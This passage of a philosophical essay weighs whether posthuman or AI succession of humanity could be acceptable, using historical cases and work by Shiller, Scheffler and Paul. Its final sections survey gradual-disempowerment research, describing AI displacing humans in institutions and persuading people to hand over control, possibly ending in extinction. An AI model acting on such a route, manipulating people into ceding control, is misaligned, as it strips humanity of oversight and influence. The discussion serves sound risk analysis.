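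Parfit discussed a personal version of this, in which two people fuse into one. He thought their compatible desires could coexist. If two desires conflicted, they would cancel out if they were equally strong, and otherwise the stronger would survive in a weaker form. Someone with unusual desires might therefore fear fusing with an ordinary person more than the ordinary person would. The hill people have a similar reason to worry, because they are outnumbered nine to one on every trait that makes them different.

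Language and customs don't blend in proportion to ancestry. A child with one hill grandparent doesn't speak a quarter of the hill language. If the valley's language is more useful at the market, the hill language could disappear within three generations even as every hill family's descendants multiply.

### Changing a culture by choice

People in Oberwart, an Austrian town near the Hungarian border, spoke both Hungarian and German for centuries. When the anthropologist Susan Gal studied the town in the 1970s, it was shifting to German, and young women were leading the change. Nobody had forbidden them to speak Hungarian, but Gal's paper "Peasant Men Can't Get Wives" (1978) explains that the language was associated with farm life, which they wanted to leave.

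Perhaps 50,000 Huguenots, French Protestants escaping persecution, fled to England in the late seventeenth century. At first they spoke French and had their own churches, but within a few generations most of their families had married English people and stopped speaking French. England no longer has a separate Huguenot people, though many English people descend from them. The persecution in France was a serious wrong, but few people think anyone wronged the Huguenots by letting them become English.

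In these cases descent continued and the culture didn't, but the reverse also happens. Conquerors brought the Hungarian language to central Europe around the end of the ninth century, yet most of the ancestry of today's Hungarians comes from other peoples. Some groups don't rely on descent at all. Benedictine monks have passed on a rule and a way of life for about 1,500 years without having children. The Mamluks, who ruled Egypt from 1250 to 1517, bought boys abroad, trained them as soldiers, and generally kept their own sons out of the ranks.

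Communities of monks and Mamluks are evidence for the view that humanity could continue through artificial children, because they show that upbringing alone can hold a community together for centuries. But these communities recruited humans, who already had the capacity to love, suffer and learn a way of life. Both groups also depended on other people to keep having children.

### Assimilation by force

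From the 1880s to the 1990s, Canada's government and churches put about 150,000 Indigenous children in residential schools. Staff punished children for speaking their own languages, many children suffered abuse, and thousands died. Duncan Campbell Scott, the official in charge, said in 1920 that he wanted "to get rid of the Indian problem" and would continue until Canada had absorbed every Indian. In 2015, Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission called the policy cultural genocide.

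Many of the pupils who survived had children, so their lines of descent continued, as the Huguenots' did. If descent were all that mattered, the schools would have done no harm beyond the deaths. The schools don't isolate the difference between choice and force, because their cruelty was terrible in itself. But even if the teachers had been kind and every child had stayed healthy, most of us would still object to a state that took children from their parents so that the parents' way of life would end with them.

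Raphael Lemkin, the Polish-Jewish lawyer who coined the word "genocide", held a similar view. In *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944) he used the word for a coordinated plan to destroy the foundations of a group's life, such as its language, religion, institutions and economy, with killing its members as only one of the methods. He wrote that the oppressor first destroys the group's own pattern of life and then imposes another. When governments drafted the Genocide Convention of 1948, they voted 25 to 16 to leave out cultural genocide, but they kept a ban on forcibly transferring a group's children to another group.

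Lemkin accepted that nations can fade away once their energies are spent. He compared this to dying of old age, and genocide to murder. He also thought that destroying a group harms everyone else, because the world loses whatever that group would have contributed. If posthumans replaced all of humanity, only they would be left to miss our contribution.

Many cases are neither fully chosen nor fully forced. In nineteenth-century Ireland, under British rule and after a famine, many Irish-speaking parents raised their children in English so the children could find work or emigrate. The parents made the decision, but other people had left them few good options. Parents who edited their children only because employers expected it would be in a similar position, though probably a less desperate one.

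A lost culture can sometimes be recovered. The last native speakers of the Miami language of the American Midwest died in the mid-twentieth century. In the 1990s Daryl Baldwin, a member of the Miami Tribe, learned it from old documents and a linguist's reconstruction of its grammar, and he and his wife raised their children to speak it. The beings in the killing case could learn all our languages from records in the same way. But Baldwin was recovering his own ancestors' language, while those beings would be learning the language of people somebody had killed to make room for them. So we can't assess descent and upbringing separately, because having one can change what it means to regain the other.

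### Lear on the Crow

In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear writes about Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow, a people of the northern American plains. Late in life, Plenty Coups told a biographer that when the buffalo went away, the hearts of his people fell to the ground, and "after this nothing happened." Yet he had since taken up farming and travelled to Washington to defend Crow land.

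Lear suggests that he meant something close to what he said. A Crow warrior could plant a stick in the ground in battle to mark a line from which he would not retreat. Once the Crow lived on a reservation and the wars between tribes had ended, a man could still push a stick into the ground, but that could no longer count as planting it in that sense. Even cooking a meal, once part of preparing for a hunt or a fight, was now only a way to stay alive. On Lear's reading, the Crow had lost the standards by which a life could go well or badly as a Crow life.

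The Crow still had the same ancestors, the same language and part of their land, and they recognised each other as Crow. Most accounts of what makes a group last would rightly say that they had continued, but this leaves out what Plenty Coups was mourning. A radically changed humanity could suffer the same loss. If the editing were slow, each generation's standards might make sense to the generations before and after it, so perhaps nobody would see their own standards collapse. If the switch took one generation, the parents might spend their old age in a world where nothing they knew how to do well still counted.

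As a boy, Plenty Coups had a dream that the elders took as a warning that the buffalo would vanish and white people would take over the country. They also took it to mean that the Crow should imitate the chickadee, a bird that listens and learns from others. Lear calls Plenty Coups's response *radical hope*, the hope that a good life will be possible even though one lacks the concepts to describe it.

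Transhumanists could cite Plenty Coups to answer Vaccari, who objects to accepting an unknown as a reason. Plenty Coups also committed himself to a future he couldn't describe, and it seems wrong to call him irrational. But he hoped on behalf of his own people, who would still be there to work out what a good Crow life could now be. He also needed this hope only because other people were destroying the life he had, so we can admire how he faced that disaster without having any reason to cause one.

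### How far the precedents can take us

Real cases are useful mainly as tests of what we care about. The descendants of both the Huguenots and the residential school pupils largely lost their ancestors' language, but we judge the two cases very differently. So we must care about something besides whether descent and culture continue. The most obvious candidate is who made the decision.

It is much harder to justify a future replacement by appealing to the past. Nobody directed the disappearance of the Neanderthals, so as a whole it was neither permissible nor impermissible, any more than a drought is. Even if hardly anyone regrets that modern humans displaced them, it doesn't follow that we can't complain if something displaces us. Individual acts within that displacement could still be wrong. If a band of modern humans killed a family to take its cave, that was murder, even if some of us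 exist because of it.

Our lack of regret about the Neanderthals is also weak evidence, because we benefited from their disappearance and none of them are left to object. The beings in the killing case would presumably feel just as little regret about us.

Another difference is that Neanderthals and modern humans were very alike. Both groups surely felt pain and cared for their children, so whichever prevailed, the world would still contain someone whose life could go well. We can't yet say that of every AI or upload that competition might produce. The two groups could also have children together, which is the only reason any Neanderthal ancestry survives. Edited and unedited people might be able to do the same for a long time, but a human and an AI can't, so precedents for interbreeding don't apply to them.

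These differences also weaken the case for treating the Neanderthals' fate as a warning. We don't know that modern humans drove them out, and hardly anyone would call the hill people's story a tragedy.

The residential schools are closer to a planned replacement than anything in prehistory. Officials had an idea of what people ought to be like and tried to make the next generation fit it. The parents in the one-generation switch differ in an important way, because they would be choosing for their own children. But people who design a new kind of human for everybody would be in much the same position as those officials, and might be just as sure that they were helping the children.

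## Whether gradual change makes succession acceptable

Many people would be appalled if posthumans replaced us overnight but are fairly calm about the same change over a thousand years. Yet nobody judges Canada's residential schools less harshly because they tried to assimilate Indigenous children over more than a century. We can test whether people are responding to the speed of replacement by changing the imagined cases one feature at a time.

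### Speed, killing and force

Slow editing and the one-generation switch differ only in pace. They produce the same beings by the same means, and the parents choose freely in both. Most people would probably find the switch reckless or eerie, but they would find killing and replacement horrifying. If the people alive today have about 40 years left on average, killing them would take away some 320 billion years of life, while the switch would take away none.

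The killing case also breaks the line of descent. To consider that break separately, suppose everyone freely decides not to have children, the last human dies of old age, and machines then build beings of the final type. Many people would find this sad, and some would think it a terrible mistake, but nobody would have committed a crime.

A slow change can also involve killing. Suppose a world government painlessly kills eight million people a year, chosen by lottery, and builds a posthuman in place of each. If births otherwise keep pace with deaths, replacing eight billion people would take a thousand years. This would be as slow as slow editing, but no better than killing everyone in an afternoon, and it may well be worse, since forty generations would live in fear of the lottery.

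Making a change slowly doesn't excuse forcing it on people. If officials secretly edited every embryo a little in each of forty generations, they would wrong forty generations of parents, while making the whole change at once would wrong one.

| Change | Duration | Killing | Force | Line of descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow editing | 1,000 years | No | No | Unbroken |
| Slow editing in secret | 1,000 years | No | Yes | Unbroken |
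| One-generation switch | About a lifetime | No | No | Unbroken |
| No more children, then new beings | About a lifetime | No | No | Broken |
| Killing and replacement | A day | Yes | Yes | Broken |
| Killing by lottery | 1,000 years | Yes | Yes | Broken |

Most of the horror at sudden replacement therefore comes from killing and force. Speed only has to explain why someone might accept slow editing but not the sudden switch.

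### Small steps and one's own kind

One writer on the forum LessWrong rejects AI succession but accepts very gradual improvement. The writer prefers their own kind as they prefer their own family, without claiming that humans are objectively better than other beings. They would not have their relatives killed or sterilised to make room for smarter and kinder strangers. But they would accept a slow change in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, with no moment at which one kind replaces another. They compare this to chimps evolving into humans, and AI succession to chimps raising llamas for meat that eventually become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over.

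The two stories differ because the llamas don't descend from the chimps and they sterilise the chimps. Pace can't be the difference, since the llamas could take just as long to evolve as we did. The writer more or less accepts that pace isn't essential. If a computer ran uploads of the writer's family and their descendants at enormous speed, and the uploads really lived those lives, the result would "perhaps" be fine, because every generation along the way would still have existed and the writer values each for its own sake. On this view, the number of steps and who takes them matter, but the number of years doesn't.

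Other users objected that we don't have to endorse a preference just because we were born with it. One said they have an inborn urge to hurt opponents and work hard to suppress it. But a preference for one's own kind seems more like love of family than vengefulness, and most people want to keep it after thinking it over.

Small steps might also preserve humanity's identity. This argument is weak by itself because of the sorites problem, in which enough small steps can add up to any change. It also needs something to persist through the steps, such as consent or shared projects.

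### Consent, harm and correction

In slow editing, each generation of parents agrees to the edits it makes. The parents in the switch agree too, so consent doesn't separate the two cases. Slow editing offers thirty-nine further chances to refuse, which are worth having if refusal remains a real option. The children don't agree to their own design in either case, and nobody can ask the first generation to approve the fortieth.

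Later generations may also consent to a change because they have got used to it. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* recalls that "test tube babies" seemed sinister to many people in 1978. About eight million people have since been born through IVF, and many insurers pay for it. The essay predicts that gene editing will become accepted in the same way, although a Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison for three years after he announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018.

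People seem to have learned something from IVF, because the children were healthy despite fears that the procedure would harm them. But the essay also points out that everybody uses smartphones and social media while deploring their effects, so we can't infer approval from use. A better test is whether people who accept a change could justify it to those who earlier rejected it, by pointing to something those people cared about. Supporters of IVF could do that, but people who have merely stopped minding a change couldn't.

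Another argument is that slow change harms nobody. Later generations can hardly complain that our choices made them worse off, since other choices would have led to different people being born. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. But the argument applies equally to the switch, and it would also excuse a serious decline. Suppose each generation's edits made life 2% worse. After forty generations, well-being would have fallen to about 45% of its original level. Something would have gone badly wrong, even though nobody was worse off than they would otherwise have been.

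But the switch might harm the parents, who would live among children who had outgrown them by the age of ten. Slow editing avoids this by keeping the gap between parents and children small.

The best practical argument for gradual change is that it lets people correct mistakes. If the designers of the switch make an error, every child has it, and the only people without it are growing old. If the editing is slow, parents can see how one set of edits turned out before making the next. But even a change spread over a thousand years may be too fast for people to catch some errors in time. If a fault appears at the age of sixty and people have children at twenty-five, two more generations will have inherited it before anyone notices. The number of people affected also matters, because a sudden change in one small town would be easier to reverse than a slow change in the whole world.

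Some faults also make the people who have them less likely to notice them. If a generation were edited to be slightly more contented, its members might be a little less inclined to ask what was wrong with them.

### Scheffler on those who come after us

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a different reason to care about pace. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks you to imagine that you will live a full life but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after you die. He expects that many activities would lose their point for you, including ones that could never have produced results in your lifetime, such as research into a cure for cancer. He also considers P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile. He thinks despair would be widespread in that world, even though nobody dies early. In his view, we rely on there being later people who value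 some of the things we value.

In *A good exit*, Handfield connects this with James Lenman's comparison of the prospect of extinction to discovering that you can't have the children you had planned on. Handfield calls this kind of loss the most powerful sort of reason we have to prolong the species. That loss is separate from the suffering a dying generation might go through. A famine would be terrible whether or not anyone survived it, so it isn't itself a reason to want the species to last longer.

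Some generation has to be the last, because the universe won't stay habitable forever. Lenman infers that, from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no very obvious difference when this happens. Handfield answers that people always have a reason to delay extinction. A delay benefits those who would otherwise have come last, and the people who come last instead would not have existed without it.

The loss falls mainly on people who live near the end. Handfield remarks that if everyone gave up philosophy soon after his death, it would threaten his own projects far more than Plato's. Slow change therefore has an advantage. Suppose a woman begins a dictionary that will take 200 years to finish. In slow editing, the people who complete it eight generations later will have undergone about a fifth of the total change, and they may still want a dictionary. In the switch, she has to leave it to beings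 of the final type.

The advantage of gradual change depends on whether the successors want to continue earlier projects, such as a lexicographer's unfinished dictionary. Children born after a sudden switch might finish it in an afternoon to please her, while slowly edited descendants might lose interest after two generations. Artificial children brought up by humans could be devoted lexicographers, and a world with them in it would be much less bleak than the childless world Scheffler describes. But these children would not comfort someone whose main attachment was to her own family line.

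### Shiller's case for replacing ourselves

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that under certain conditions we ought to choose something very like the case of artificial children. Shiller assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, so that they can be conscious, fall in love and enjoy mathematics. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out our faults, such as cruelty, unfulfillable desires and bodies that decay. Evolution gave us traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made anyone happy.

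He adds the *Future Beneficence Principle*, under which we should make a fairly small sacrifice if it would make later generations much better off, even when different beings will come into existence as a result.

Shiller supports the principle by comparing it with one that most people already accept, that we shouldn't enrich ourselves when doing so harms future generations far more than it benefits us. For example, it would be wrong to go on warming the climate for profit. The people who suffered would owe their existence to our choice, so no particular person would be worse off than they would otherwise have been. The wrong must therefore be choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. It is then hard to explain why we may decline to choose the better future when it requires little sacrifice from us. He also points out that most large policies have both good and bad effects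 on the distant future, so if only the bad effects counted, we could adopt hardly any of them.

One could answer that we must not make the future worse than it would be on its present course, but needn't make it better. Shiller doubts that there is such a course when so much depends on what we decide.

Shiller derives the *Artificial Replacement Thesis* from all this. It holds that once we can design creatures that live significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer the extinction of the human race and devote our resources to them. He rules out force and suicide. People would die at the usual age and have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the last. The final humans needn't be lonely, because they would have one another and their artificial children. Shiller says this would be "the good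 and decent thing for us to do as a species", but he doesn't claim that it is a strict duty or that anyone should be barred from having biological children.

His argument resembles procreative beneficence, with the difference that the benefits continue through every later generation. He answers three objections:

- *Imperfection makes life better.* Perhaps a life without obstacles would be shallow. Shiller replies that designers could include whatever imperfections help. It would be very lucky if we already had the best possible amount of misery, and nobody teaches children to be bad with money so that solvency will mean more to them later.
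- *We could perfect humans instead.* He thinks it will be easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair. Even perfected humans would also need food and a great deal of space.
- *Humans add to the world's diversity.* Artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than we do. If the species itself has value, a small number of humans in a few communities would be enough to preserve it.

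Shiller also gives three grounds on which a sceptic could reasonably reject the argument. We might be unable to create artificial minds, or to know whether we had succeeded. Something about us might be irreplaceable, though he finds it ad hoc to claim that our naturalness is. Or we might owe very little to future generations, a view he considers extreme.

G. A. Cohen would have chosen the second way out, since he thought we could value a thing as the particular thing it is. Shiller treats attachment to our species as a bias like favouring one's own sex or race. But a mother who prefers her own son to a more gifted boy isn't making the same mistake as a racist, so Shiller needs to say more about why loyalty to humanity is like racism rather than like the mother's preference.

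Shiller's two conditions, that nobody uses force and that we lose little, are also more restrictive than they look. If even one couple in a hundred kept having large families, humanity would not go extinct, so free choice would probably produce a smaller human population living beside a large artificial one. Shiller could accept that result, since he allows for a few human communities. As for the loss, people would have to give up raising biological children, which many want more than anything else. Whether artificial children could make up for this is partly Scheffler's question about heirs.

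Shiller's plan for artificial children would be fast compared with slow editing. If people stopped having biological children tomorrow, the last human would die in about 120 years. Shrinking each generation instead could take longer. If each were half the size of the one before, the population would fall from eight billion to one in about 33 generations, or roughly 800 years. That would be gentler on the living, because there would be human children around for most of that time. By Shiller's reasoning, though, humans would also go on using resources that others could use better.

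But he could accept delay on the grounds that we might not be able to recognise an artificial mind, a doubt he calls "a very reasonable stance". If the artificial children turned out to feel nothing, a large remaining human population could still reverse course. If humans had already died out, nobody would be left to experience the loss or anything else.

### When every generation approves

Even if every generation endorses the next, it doesn't follow that the whole change is acceptable. If each generation keeps 99% of its predecessor's values, only about 37% of the original values will remain after 100 generations, or about 2,500 years. To keep half of them, each generation would have to pass on about 99.3%.

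Losing values isn't always bad. Few of us regret that we no longer share Aristotle's views on slavery. Later generations' approval is good evidence that a change was good when people changed their minds for reasons they can explain, but weaker evidence when earlier steps in the change altered the people who now approve of it.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the danger of gradual change in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Gandhi refuses to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer, however much money we offer. But he accepts a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill, because he will still be extremely peaceful and can give the money to charity. Then we offer him another pill on the same terms. Even if he decided at the start that five pills were safe, by the time he considers a sixth he is slightly less worried by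 murder than when he set that limit. Alexander suggests that Gandhi bind himself to a limit before he takes the first pill.

Binding later generations is harder to justify than binding oneself. If we set the limit on change for them, we might stop them from learning something, as our ancestors would have stopped us if they had made their values compulsory.

The philosopher L. A. Paul identifies a different problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She imagines that you have the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say it's wonderful. But you can't know what being a vampire is like until you become one, and the change will also alter what you care about. Your friends' enthusiasm therefore tells you little about whether it would be good for you as you are now. Paul thinks becoming a parent is a real choice of this kind. She suggests that such a choice can still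 be rational if you make it to discover what the new life is like, rather than because you expect to enjoy it.

Someone considering a growing implant would be in this position. Small steps would help, because she could probably imagine being slightly cleverer, but she could never compare the beginning with the end. A critic of Paul might say that we can rely on statistics about how similar people have fared, as prospective parents can. That would work for the thousandth person to get an implant, provided the earlier recipients aren't praising it only because it changed what they like. It wouldn't help us with the fortieth generation of slow editing, because nobody has gone through it before us.

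Competition can also lead people to approve each step while disliking the result. Suppose a university admits the 1,000 applicants with the highest scores, and parents can buy an edit that adds ten points to a child's score but makes her enjoy idle conversation less. Each family that buys it gives its child an advantage. Once every family has bought it, the same 1,000 children get in, but every child enjoys idle conversation less. Every purchase was voluntary, yet the parents might all have voted for a ban. Selection among copies of emulated minds could have a similar effect even with no parents making choices.

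A majority can also take away the option of having unenhanced children. A LessWrong user replying to the opponent of AI succession thought that most people might come to regard having an unenhanced child as a form of child abuse. Each step towards that view could be sincere, and having a child like us would still end up illegal.

### Gradual disempowerment

In all these examples, people at least make decisions about what their successors will be like. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow change that nobody would have to choose. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on people. A government that needs its citizens' taxes, labour and military service has to keep them reasonably content. If AI could replace people in all these roles, the same institutions could carry on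 with much less reason to look after them.

The changes would reinforce each other. Companies that replaced their workers would have more money to influence governments. Governments that drew their revenue from those companies would depend less on voters. AI systems would produce more and more of what people read and watch, and might persuade them that handing over control was sensible. This could happen without any AI rebelling. Kulveit and colleagues also think that making each system do what its designers want would not be enough to prevent it, and that the process could end in human extinction, because the resources people need could go to other uses.

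They expect this process to be hard to stop partly because there would be no obvious moment at which to stop it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as something that no single agent brings about through a single defining event. Of military AI, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect the small losses until they had already ceded their authority. (It adds that researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment.)

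The early stages might look like people getting useful help. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Those teams could win by being more efficient, even if their work reflected human values less well. More of the economically and culturally important work would then drift away from what people value.

Slow change can be worse than sudden change in that it prompts less public debate. Anyone who wanted to replace humanity within one generation would have to propose it, and parliaments, churches and newspapers would argue about it for years. But nobody debates the future of humanity when a company automates one more department.

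Delegation isn't in itself a loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that permanent disempowerment requires both that people lose their influence and that they have no realistic way to restore it. A town that hires a company to run its waterworks can dismiss the company as long as someone else in the town understands the pumps. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose control of small matters while keeping it over larger ones. They can also lose control without any AI gaining it, and Chin and colleagues note that losses of this kind have long been possible.

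In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks the gradual scenario is implausible because people in it are too passive. He objects that it includes only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas real people notice what is happening to them, interpret it and organise. He cites the Luddites, who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to diverge, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

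He is probably right that the change would not be smooth. But he admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the looms stayed. He also expects that resistance could bring serious social conflict, which would create the moment of decision that gradual change otherwise lacks.

Defenders of the argument think people could keep formal authority over AI without real control, much as British tax collectors still work in the king's name although he no longer has any real say in what they collect. Critics answer that kings noticed they were losing power, since Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed. Some critics also think that AI systems which truly did what their owners wanted would warn them if they were losing control and help them stay in charge. Defenders reply that a government's AI might serve the state as an institution more faithfully than it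 served any person in it.

In a comment on the online announcement of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit 2025), Matthew Barnett asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. Aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution, and few people think that was bad. In a 2024 comment on a different paper, *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he had complained that "disempowerment" is vague. It could cover a world in which humans receive less than 1% of all income but live very well, as well as much worse worlds.

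The distinction is useful, and a comfortable minority is better off than a starving one. But the aristocrats lost power to people who could plainly suffer and flourish, and they could still vote, work and marry into the families that were overtaking them. We don't know that AI systems have lives that can go well. A comfortable humanity without influence would have to trust that its comfort would continue, and it would have no say in whether anything replaced it.

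One remedy would be to create the moments of decision that slow change lacks. People could agree in advance to stop every 25 years and vote on the whole course of change since it began, with a record of what the first generation had valued. The voters' values would have drifted, as Gandhi's did, so it would help to hear from people who had declined enhancement. Their values would have drifted too, but for different reasons, and they might notice losses that everyone else had stopped minding. They would need enough power for their objections to count.
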